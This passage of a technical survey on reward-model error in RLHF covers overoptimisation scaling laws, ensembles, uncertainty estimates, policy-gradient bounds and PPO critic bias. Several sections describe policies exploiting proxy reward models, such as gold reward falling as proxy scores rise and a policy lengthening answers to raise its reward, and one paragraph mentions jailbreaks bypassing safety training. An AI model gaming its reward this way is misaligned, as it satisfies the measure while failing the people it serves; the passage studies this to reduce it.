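In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Fluri cautions that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and leaves open how many of the problems in real RLHF come from these failures. The definition of safety ignores how likely a reward model is and assumes perfect optimisation. In practice, when choosing the best of 16 samples, a response with a 1% probability appears in about 15% of attempts, but a one-in-a-million response almost never appears. PPO also learns only from what it samples, so a single very rare response may never affect it. A whole style of response is a more plausible danger, because shared parameters let the policy move towards it gradually.

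Experiments suggest that a reward model's accuracy helps predict how well its policy will do, but is far from sufficient to determine it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the share of the possible improvement that its policy achieved was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models of similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. Approximation error in the reward model cannot explain these differences, because all ten models had the same architecture and the one treated as the true reward was therefore always inside the model class.

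*RewardBench 2* (2025) gives more reassuring evidence. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, all the reasonably accurate ones that matched the training set-up raised the policy to about the same level. This was close to the level of a comparable DPO model, which scored 60.3, up from 54.1 before preference training. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, as expected when context coverage is poor, and even more when it started from a different base model.

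How well accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the test data. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality across 17 reward models, while accuracy on another explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 on a third benchmark, for reward models that generate written judgements. A weak correlation can have causes other than false scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if its scores are too close together, in which case the regret is optimisation error.

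These experiments measure average quality, so a failure confined to rare responses would barely change their results. Fluri and colleagues suggest that such failures may help explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safety training. The evidence for this is indirect, because even policies trained on a perfect reward can fail against adversarial inputs, as Casper and colleagues note.

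## Reward models of different sizes against one fixed standard

The ten reward models that Wen and colleagues compared all had the same architecture, so they don't show the effect of a larger or smaller model class. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the size in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, treated its scores as the true reward, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. The gold model can score any response, so they could track the true reward throughout optimisation, which would be very expensive with human judges.

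### How the gold reward rises and falls

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The proxies had the same architecture but only 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred, so the labels had no noise. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10,000 for testing.

They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and PPO without a KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which corresponds to a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the starting policy. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern called *overoptimisation*.

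Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's gold reward to 0. The gold reward then follows one of two curves, with constants a and b that depend on the proxy:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| Slope | a − 2b d | a − b − b log d |
| Peak, where the slope is zero | d = a/(2b) | d = exp(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/(4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
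| Back to zero | d = a/b | d = exp(a/b) |

Best-of-n therefore loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Small changes in b have large effects. If a is 1 and b falls from 0.2 to 0.16, the peak gain from best-of-n rises from 1.25 to 1.56, but the number of samples needed to reach it rises from about 1,400 per prompt to about 47,000.

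Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small changes to the policy.

### Effects of size, data and the policy

When every proxy was trained on 90,000 comparisons, *b* fell smoothly as proxy size increased. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit proxies of all sizes, so larger proxies did better only because their *b* was smaller.

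Gao and colleagues suggest separate causes for a and b. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, half of each gain in proxy score would be a gain in gold score. Such noise would never make the gold score fall, so it can explain only why a is lower than the proxy's own slope. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to responses unlike the training data, on which the proxy scores stop tracking the gold scores.

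More data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though a and b changed less regularly with data than with size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but the gold rewards of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding rests on only two policy sizes. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

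### What the design can separate

A smaller proxy trained on the same comparisons can differ from a larger one in both approximation error and estimation error. A larger model class normally has more estimation error, but a larger pretrained model starts with better features and may need fewer comparisons. The gap in error between two sizes could therefore overstate or understate the difference in approximation error.

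Optimisation error is easier to rule out, at least for small datasets, because adding data lowered the loss far more than training longer on the same data. With 2,000 comparisons, the proxies' average test loss was 0.686, against 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

The differences between sizes at 90,000 comparisons come closest to isolating approximation error, because estimation error is smallest there, though still not negligible. Gao and colleagues trained every combination of size and data for best-of-n. Beyond the 2,000-comparison threshold, proxies of all sizes improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. That could mean the small proxies were approaching the limit of their class, or that the large ones learned more from each comparison.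 Distinguishing these explanations would require enough data for each size to stop improving.

The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter proxy would have been a useful control because its model class contains the gold model. Its approximation error would be zero, so any shortfall would come from the other two errors.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal test loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If so, approximation error harms the policy no more than an equal amount of estimation error.

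### A bound that includes network size

Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same trade-off mathematically. They study off-policy evaluation, which uses data generated by one policy to estimate how much reward another would earn. They approximate the reward with a deep network, and assume only that the reward is a smooth function of a few underlying features, not that the network can represent it exactly.

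Let W be the number of nonzero weights in the network, K the number of comparisons, m the number of underlying features, and q the smoothness of the reward, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the reward model's mean squared error is

W^(−q/m) + W/K.

The first term is approximation error and the second is estimation error. The two balance when W is about K^(m/(q + m)), and the squared error is then about K^(−q/(q + m)). With q = 2 and m = 2, the best network size grows as the square root of K, and halving the squared error takes four times as many comparisons. If m, the number of underlying features, is 18 instead of 2, halving the squared error takes about 1,000 times as many comparisons as before the halving.

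The resulting error in a policy's estimated value is the square root of this quantity, multiplied by a factor for the mismatch between the policy's responses and the judged ones. Other terms cover the value network. The theorem assumes that this network's targets are smooth at every step, which matters only if an episode has more than one step.

The theorem does not predict Gao and colleagues' curves because it assumes a policy fixed in advance and a network that learned everything from the comparisons. Optimisation instead selects a policy partly because the reward model overrates its responses. With K fixed, the bound also eventually rises with W, but Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies gave better gold scores overall, up to 3 billion parameters. Pretraining probably explains this difference, since fine-tuning on comparisons may change a pretrained network in only a few effective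 directions.

### Larger and more accurate reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On this curve, increasing the reward by as much again as it rose between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take a total of about 1.2 billion comparisons.

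Approximation error should eventually stop this growth, but the experiment cannot show whether the growth was close to stopping. The curve is already so flat that a ceiling would be hard to see, and Aouad and colleagues compared it only with other curves that rise without limit. Their theoretical explanation bounds the gain that any method could get from M comparisons, so it concerns a shortage of information and doesn't involve a model class.

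In most studies that train policies, larger reward models give better results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy, and the largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. On reasoning tasks, *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) reports gains of 3 to 4 percentage points from replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model with a 7-billion-parameter one, although that model scores steps of reasoning and is not trained on human comparisons.

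The most detailed recent study is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). Its reward models are language models that compare two stories and pick the better one. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes for stories, labelled the reward models' training data and rated the policies trained with them. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points normally means winning about 64% of comparisons. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating was 1,488 with a reward model of the same size, 1,549 with one of 8 billion parameters and 1,719 with one of 14 billion. Using a reward model larger than the policy can therefore still improve the policy.

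A reward model's accuracy predicted the quality of the trained policy less well than its size did. At every size, reward models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set than those that gave only a verdict. But the verdict-only models produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Among successive versions of a single 4-billion-parameter reward model, one with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. These versions share an architecture, so approximation error cannot explain why the less accurate one did better.

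The comparison between reasoning and verdict-only models depends on the gold model, which is also verdict-only and belongs to the same model family. A different judge from that family preferred the verdict-only models' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. Policies also received high ratings despite a loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy opened with the same line.

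Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a reward model when its scores are too close together. In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were close together trained a worse policy than less accurate models did, and for a short time a proxy worked better than the true reward.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A common remedy for overoptimisation is to train several reward models and distrust the scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Suppose four models give a response 3 and the fifth gives it −2. The mean is 2 and the minimum is −2. The variance is 4, so the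 penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 0. A response that all five rate at 1 would score lower than this one under the mean but higher under the other two rules.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one formula, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where E is the average over the possible rewards r. The formula gives the mean reward when β is very large, the minimum when β is very small, and approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β in between.

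Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped 25% of the labels in some runs. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over single models, and by about 75% with flipped labels. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation, but using the mean did not when labels were noisy. These gains were measured at the end of a fixed sampling budget, so they come partly from preventing losses that a developer could also have avoided by stopping when gold reward peaked.

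Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and with a small KL penalty of 0.01 they prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which substantially reduced performance. Ensembles still helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, so their benefit added to that of using larger reward models.

An ensemble can reduce estimation error, but neither plain averaging nor the cautious rules can correct an approximation error that every member shares. In the three-answer example with unlimited comparisons of all three pairs, five linear reward models would agree perfectly on the same wrong ranking. Their variance would be zero, and all three rules would return that ranking.

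Large networks with different seeds don't agree this completely, but their errors still overlap. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when the members came from different pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, partly because all its members came from one language model.

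Ensembles are also expensive, since every member must score every response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model's features φ instead:

u(x, y) = c × √(φᵀ M⁻¹ φ).

Here M is the sum of φφᵀ over the judged responses, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and c depends on the data and the desired confidence. The estimate is large when a response's features point in a direction that the judged responses rarely cover. In PPO runs on dialogue and summarisation, the estimate tracked the gap between proxy and gold rewards.

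This estimate can also miss approximation error. Suppose people compare only the short and medium answers, 10,000 times. The features of these answers, [1, 0] and [½, ½], cover both dimensions, so the formula gives the long answer, which nobody judged, an uncertainty of 0.022c, compared with 0.010c for each of the other two. For a fixed c, more comparisons of the same pair would shrink all three uncertainties towards zero, even if the long answer were worthless. The theorem behind the estimate includes a constant error that need not shrink, but the method leaves it out because it is the same for every response.

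## A policy-gradient algorithm with an error that more data does not remove

Even with an exact reward model, a policy can improve only in ways that its parameters allow, as in the example with two prompts and one parameter. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows how such a limit affects each training update and bounds the resulting loss of reward.

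### Each update as a regression

Policy-gradient methods repeatedly move the policy's parameters in a direction that raises expected reward. *Natural policy gradient*, one of the methods PPO builds on, rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. The rescaled step is the solution to a least-squares problem whose target is the *advantage* adv(s, a), which is how much more reward action a earns in state s than the policy does there on average.

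Suppose the policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(θ · φ(s, a)), and let φ̄(s) be the policy's average features in state s. Each update finds the w that minimises the average of

(adv(s, a) − w · (φ(s, a) − φ̄(s)))²

over the states and actions that the current policy produces. It then replaces θ with θ + ηw, where η is the step size. If some w matches every advantage exactly, the update favours the better actions in every state. Otherwise, w is a compromise between states.

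In the two-prompt example, give response A the feature +1 and response B the feature −1 on both prompts, and start from a policy that chooses each half the time. On s1, the advantage is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. On s2 the signs are reversed. The best shared step is therefore

w = 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The fit predicts an advantage of 0.2 for A on both prompts. The squared error is (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 on s1 and (−0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.49 on s2, which averages 0.21 over the training prompts. The calculation uses the exact advantages and the true mixture of prompts, so more samples or regression steps would not change these errors. On s2 the update has the wrong sign, so it makes the right answer less likely.

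The update also shifts the policy towards A on the new prompt, s3. The squared misfit there is 0.09 if A suits s3 and 0.49 if B does.

### The error where the best policy goes

The best w in this example is 0.2 at every later update too. With η = 1, each update adds 0.4 to the log odds of A.

| Updates | Probability of A | Average reward | Right answers on s2 | Squared misfit on the policy's own responses | Squared misfit on the best policy's responses |
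|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.65 | 12% | 0.088 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 98.2% | 0.69 | 1.8% | 0.015 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.70 | 0.03% | 0.0003 | 0.59 |

The misfit on the policy's own responses falls almost to zero, because when a policy always gives the same answer, that answer's advantage is zero. A developer who monitored only this misfit would see the regression improve while the answers to s2 got worse. The misfit grows on the responses of the best possible policy, which answers B on s2.

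Agarwal and colleagues call the quantity in the last column the *transfer error*. It is the mean squared error of the best fit, measured on the states and actions of a comparison policy, usually the best one. Their bound on the regret after T updates has the form

C/((1 − γ)√T) + √(κ × ε_stat/(1 − γ)³) + √ε_transfer/(1 − γ).

The first term is optimisation error. C depends on the number of actions, the largest w allowed, and how smoothly the log probabilities vary with the parameters. In the second term, ε_stat is the estimation error of the regression, and κ measures how much that error can grow on the comparison policy's features. The discount γ is 0 when a whole response is one action.

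The bound holds if training starts from a uniform policy with a step size tuned to T, κ is finite, and the transfer error stays below ε_transfer at every update. It applies to the best of the T policies, which may not be the last, and does not include a KL penalty.

In the example, the first two terms vanish with enough updates and exact advantages, and the bound becomes √0.588 = 0.77, while the actual regret is 0.3. Much of the gap comes from squaring the misfit. An intermediate step in the proof uses the signed average of the misfit, which is 0.42 at every update. If the comparison policy always answers A, the signed average is zero because the errors on s1 and s2 cancel. The proof then correctly implies that training approaches the best policy in the class.

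The choice of training data also affects estimation error and approximation error differently. For a variant that fits total rewards instead of advantages, Agarwal and colleagues prove that a well-chosen starting distribution can always keep κ at or below the number of features. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, this distribution needs at most 17 million state-action pairs. No such guarantee covers approximation error, which their general bound multiplies by the largest ratio of any pair's probability under the comparison distribution to its probability under the training distribution, much as Amortila and colleagues' result does. This ratio is infinite if the comparison distribution includes even one pair that the training distribution lacks. The transfer error can be far smaller than this bound, since a fit may remain accurate on new pairs.

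### Learning the reward from comparisons

*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) extends this analysis to rewards learned from human comparisons. Its algorithm, PG-RLHF, builds on an algorithm for known rewards that *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) introduced. Both keep a *policy cover*, a collection of all the policies trained so far, so that later training can start from any state those policies reach. For a language model, this would mean continuing from a partial response.

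PG-RLHF runs in N phases. In each phase, the algorithm first samples the latest policy's behaviour and updates a matrix Σ, which records how well past policies have covered each direction in feature space. It then collects M comparisons. In each pair, one response comes from an earlier policy, starting from a state in the cover, and the other comes from a fixed baseline policy. The algorithm fits a linear reward model to people's choices by maximum likelihood.

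Next, PG-RLHF adds a bonus to the reward of any action for which φᵀΣ⁻¹φ exceeds a threshold b. This encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses, whereas Zhang and colleagues use almost the same expression to make a policy more cautious about them. With the reward and the bonus fixed, the algorithm makes T natural-gradient updates. For each update, it samples S states and actions, continues each one to the end to estimate its total reward, and regresses these totals on the features. It therefore needs no critic, so the analysis has no critic error to account for. The algorithm outputs a policy chosen at random from those of all phases.

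The bound on regret has five terms. The table leaves out constants and the factor 1/(1 − γ), which all five terms share. The number of features is d.

| Source of error | Term | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer error | √(number of actions × ε_transfer) | better features |
| Number of iterations | 1/√T | more updates per phase |
| Policy evaluation | √(bN)/S^(1/4) | more sampled episodes per update |
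| Reward estimation | √(bNd)/M^(1/4) | more comparisons per phase |
| Exploration bonus | d/(bN) | more phases or a higher threshold |

Du and colleagues point out that the transfer error is the only term that can remain with unlimited samples. The other terms can still shrink slowly. Halving the exploration term requires doubling bN, which increases the reward-estimation term, so halving both takes 64 times as many comparisons per phase.

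The theorem assumes that the true reward is linear in the features, so the remaining error term does not come from the reward model. If a whole response is a single action, there are no later rewards to add, so a linear function can fit the total reward exactly and the transfer error is zero. The term matters when a response takes several steps. Suppose two possible first tokens have the same features and neither earns any reward until the end of the response, but one leads to a correct solution and the other to a wrong one. The reward can still be exactly linear, but the policy must give both tokens equal probability because their features are the same.

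For token-by-token training, the guarantee is also very weak. After tuning, the transfer term is 2√(number of actions × ε_transfer)/(1 − γ), and no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the bound is therefore informative only if the typical misfit, √ε_transfer, is below 0.0028. This misfit weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including thousands that no sensible policy would choose. The 2019 bound avoids the factor for the number of actions by fitting advantages directly and measuring the misfit on the comparison policy's actions.

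The result helps explain why RLHF needs relatively few human judgements. The reward model stays fixed for T updates, and each update needs many sampled episodes but no new comparisons. In the largest setting Du and colleagues tested, with 30 phases of 200 updates each, the algorithm would use 75,000 comparisons and about 30 million episodes. But their experiments do not test the error that remains with more data. The environment has 22 states and 5 actions, and each of the 110 state-action pairs has its own feature. This is equivalent to using a table, so the transfer error is zero.

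### Wrong direction or slow progress

A reward curve can go flat because the updates point in the wrong direction for some prompts or because they are too small to have a visible effect. In the two-prompt example, average reward levels off at 0.70 because training has pushed s2 as far as possible towards the wrong answer. If training instead starts from a policy that answers A only 0.1% of the time, an ordinary gradient step is initially about 250 times smaller than a natural one, because it equals the natural step multiplied by 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. Reaching p = 50% takes about 640 ordinary updates but only 18 natural ones. With ordinary updates, average reward stays near 0.30 for hundreds of steps, even though the policy is moving towards the best one in the class.

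Plotting a separate curve for each prompt helps distinguish these cases, which is impossible from the average curve alone. When the policy starts at 50:50, the curve for s2 falls from the first update while the average rises. A policy with a separate parameter for each prompt would improve on both prompts, even if slowly.

*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) shows both patterns in problems with one prompt, two features and four responses worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. In the first problem, the natural gradient reaches the response worth 9 within 85 updates. The ordinary gradient also reaches it, but takes millions of updates, with long plateaus near 7 and 8. In another problem, the natural gradient settles permanently at 8. A curve that is flat at 8 could therefore show either a temporary plateau or permanent convergence.

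The permanent failure occurs because the regression assigns 3.6 to the response whose true reward is 8 and −0.6 to the one whose true reward is 9. Every update therefore lowers the odds of the best response relative to the second best, and further training only concentrates more of the policy's probability on a wrong response. Mei and colleagues prove that training with the version of the natural gradient they study reaches the best response from every starting point if and only if the fitted rewards rank that response first.

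The ordinary gradient has a different condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. It succeeds if some weighting of the features ranks all the responses correctly and each response's feature vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other response's. In a third problem, no weighting ranks all the responses correctly, and the ordinary gradient gets stuck at 8 while the natural gradient succeeds.

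The approximation errors in the three problems are almost equal, at 14.2, 14.6 and 14.3, and Mei and colleagues conclude that approximation error cannot predict which method will succeed. These examples are weaker evidence than they appear, because the regression has no constant term. Most of the error therefore reflects the overall level of the rewards, which does not affect which policy is best. With a constant term, the errors are 0.32, 0.63 and 1.58, and the ordinary gradient fails only on the problem with the largest error. Subtracting 7.5 from every reward also removes the natural gradient's failure. The overall reward level is arbitrary in RLHF, so whether the natural gradient failed would depend on an arbitrary choice unless training used advantages.

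*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives a more convincing example. It has three responses with rewards of 12, 8 and 4, which a linear function of two features matches exactly. Even so, ordinary policy gradient never reaches the best response from some starting points.

In all these problems, the policy class includes policies that choose the best response almost every time, so the loss is optimisation error in Bottou and Bousquet's terms. Running the same algorithm for longer would not remove it, but a different starting point or algorithm might. Neither change would help with s2 in the two-prompt example, because the policy class itself is the limit there.

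### Neural policies and rare states

The 2019 bound of Agarwal and colleagues also covers neural policies if their log probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters. Networks with the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs, do not strictly meet this condition. A more serious problem is that the regression uses the network's derivatives as features, and these change with every update. The transfer error must therefore stay small for every set of features that arises during training, and nobody can check this in advance.

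Du and colleagues analyse a version of PG-RLHF with two-layer ReLU networks, training only the first layer. They approximate each network by a linear function of features fixed at the start of training. This adds a second error that more data does not remove. The error shrinks only as the network's width to the power −1/16, so halving it takes a network 65,536 times as wide. But the constant in the reward-estimation term grows exponentially with the square root of the width, so the number of comparisons needed soon becomes too large to collect. These are limits of the proof and do not show that real networks need such widths. The analysis also gives little information about how a large pretrained model changes its features during training.

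Bounds based on transfer error allow large errors in states that good policies rarely reach. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, call misspecification *locally bounded* if the error is small on average over the states and actions that the relevant policies produce, even if it is large for some states and actions. A *globally bounded* error must be small everywhere, which is a much stronger requirement for a language model because the number of possible texts is vast.

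Earlier work had established this tolerance of locally bounded errors mainly for policy-based methods, which estimate values by running each policy to the end. This makes them robust, but they need many samples because each new policy requires new data. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many samples with the best policy-based method that Li and Yang cite, compared with 100 times for methods that learn a value function or a model of the environment. Li and Yang prove that these more sample-efficient methods can also tolerate such errors.

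The bound on the algorithm's total regret over K episodes grows as √K + Kζ, where ζ is the local error. Dividing by K gives a bound on average regret per episode that is proportional to 1/√K + ζ. If ζ is 0.01, the two terms are equal at 10,000 episodes, and further training could at most halve this bound.

A policy can fail completely on a rare prompt even when its average error is small. If s2 makes up 1% of prompts instead of 30%, the best shared step from a 50:50 policy rises from 0.2 to 0.49, and the average squared misfit falls from 0.21 to 0.0099. But the squared misfit on s2 alone rises from 0.49 to 0.98. The fully trained policy has an average reward of 0.99 and always answers s2 incorrectly.

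## Value estimates for unfinished responses in PPO

PG-RLHF estimates an action's value by letting the policy finish the response. PPO instead usually relies on its critic's predictions for unfinished responses. Nearly all of these are new to the critic, since with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the response to a single prompt can begin with about a billion different token pairs. The critic therefore depends on function approximation even for prompts that appear many times in training.

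### The clipped objective

For each batch of sampled responses, PPO estimates an advantage Â for every token and takes several gradient steps. Let ρ be the new policy's probability for a token divided by the old policy's. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

min(ρ × Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â),

where "clip" keeps ρ within the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. If the advantage is negative, the same holds for lowering it by more than 20%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

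Clipping limits the size of a step but does not correct its direction. If the advantage estimate Â has the wrong sign, PPO makes the better token less likely, and it can do so again with the next batch.

### How the critic enters the advantage

PPO normally computes Â by generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots. Let V(s) be the critic's prediction in state s and r the reward for a single token, which is usually zero until the last one. Then

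δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is the change in predicted reward after one more token, plus any reward received. The discount γ is normally 1 in RLHF. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on the actual outcome.

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and Âₜ = R − V(sₜ), where R is the final reward. V(sₜ) is then only a baseline. It doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses in sₜ, and because the token probabilities sum to one, its average effect on the policy gradient is zero. A bad critic makes the gradient noisier, but averaging over more samples reduces the noise. In PPO, the average effect is only approximately zero, because the sign of Âₜ affects which tokens are clipped.

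With λ below 1, and n tokens still to come after the current one, the estimate becomes

Âₜ = (1 − λ)[V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V(sₜ₊ₙ)] + λⁿR − V(sₜ).

When λ is below 1, the critic's predictions for later states replace part of the observed outcome. These predictions depend on which token the policy chose, so their errors do not cancel and the estimated gradient is biased. More samples make the estimate more precise but do not remove the bias. If the critic is exact, there is no bias at any λ.

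### Favouring the worse continuation

Suppose users send two kinds of maths problem equally often, and the policy starts half its solutions with algebra and half with trial and error. The critic's value estimate can depend on the opening but not on the kind of problem.

| | Algebra | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| True value on the first kind | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| True value on the second kind | 0.4 | 0.8 |
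| Best prediction the critic can make | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The critic's best predictions are the averages over both kinds of problem, and unlimited data would not change them, so their error is approximation error. Before the opening, the expected reward is 0.6 on either kind, so with λ = 0 the estimated advantage is −0.05 for algebra and +0.05 for trial and error on every problem. On the first kind, the true advantages are +0.1 for algebra and −0.1 for trial and error, so training favours trial and error, the worse continuation.

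If training continues until the policy always uses trial and error, its success rate falls from 60% to 50% on the first kind and rises to 80% on the second. The average rises from 60% to 65%, so it doesn't show the drop on the first kind. With λ = 1 and the same critic, a policy network that can distinguish the two kinds would learn the right opening for each and reach 75%.

For values of λ between 0 and 1, the result depends on the length of the response. If the opening is one token and the predictions stay at 0.55 and 0.65 until the end, the estimated advantage of algebra over trial and error on the first kind is −0.1 + 0.3λⁿ, where n is the number of tokens after the opening. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, this has the right sign only if n is at most 21. With λ = 0.99, the limit is 109. A real critic's predictions would probably improve as the answer neared completion, which would reduce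 the bias.

### Checking a critic against sampled continuations

A language model can resume from any partial response, so researchers can measure a state's true value by sampling many continuations. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used this method in *VinePPO* to test critics trained with PPO. They trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and competition maths problems (MATH). A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0, so the results come from verifiable tasks rather than human judgements.

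Kazemnejad and colleagues divided solutions into reasoning steps and averaged the outcomes of 256 continuations from each step. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of this average. For the larger model on MATH, the critic's accuracy rose gradually to 65% over training, while averages of nine continuations were correct 70–90% of the time. The threshold is easier to meet when success is almost certain or almost impossible. Nine outcomes cannot average within 0.05 of 0.5, for example, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9.

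They also sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so about as often as random guessing would. Yet the critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. One explanation is that a critic can learn which problems the policy usually solves without learning which steps help. Ranking steps is also hard because most of them barely change the chance of success.

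The critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution, while the sampled estimates became more accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that memorisation is enough for the critic at early steps, which resemble the training data, but not at later steps, which are more varied. PPO also diverged when they made responses more diverse by raising the sampling temperature to 1.0. Both findings suggest that the critic generalises poorly to new states, but neither shows that approximation error is the cause, because a critic of the same size might do better with more data or a policy that stopped changing.

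VinePPO replaces the critic with the average reward of nine continuations sampled from each step. With the larger model, it matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in 2.8 times fewer updates and about 1.5 times less time. With the smaller model, it took 9 times fewer updates and about 3 times less time. Both times include the extra sampling.

The PPO runs used λ = 1, which had worked best in a search between 0.95 and 1. At this setting, the critic's errors added variance but did not bias the direction of the updates, so VinePPO's gain must come mainly from less noisy advantages. If the policy succeeds half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single outcome and 0.24 for the difference between two nine-sample averages.

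### Collapse in long reasoning

Critic errors can do more damage in longer responses. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length about competition maths. The rewards also came from a program that checked answers. With common PPO settings, responses became much shorter, and the model solved only 5.6% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

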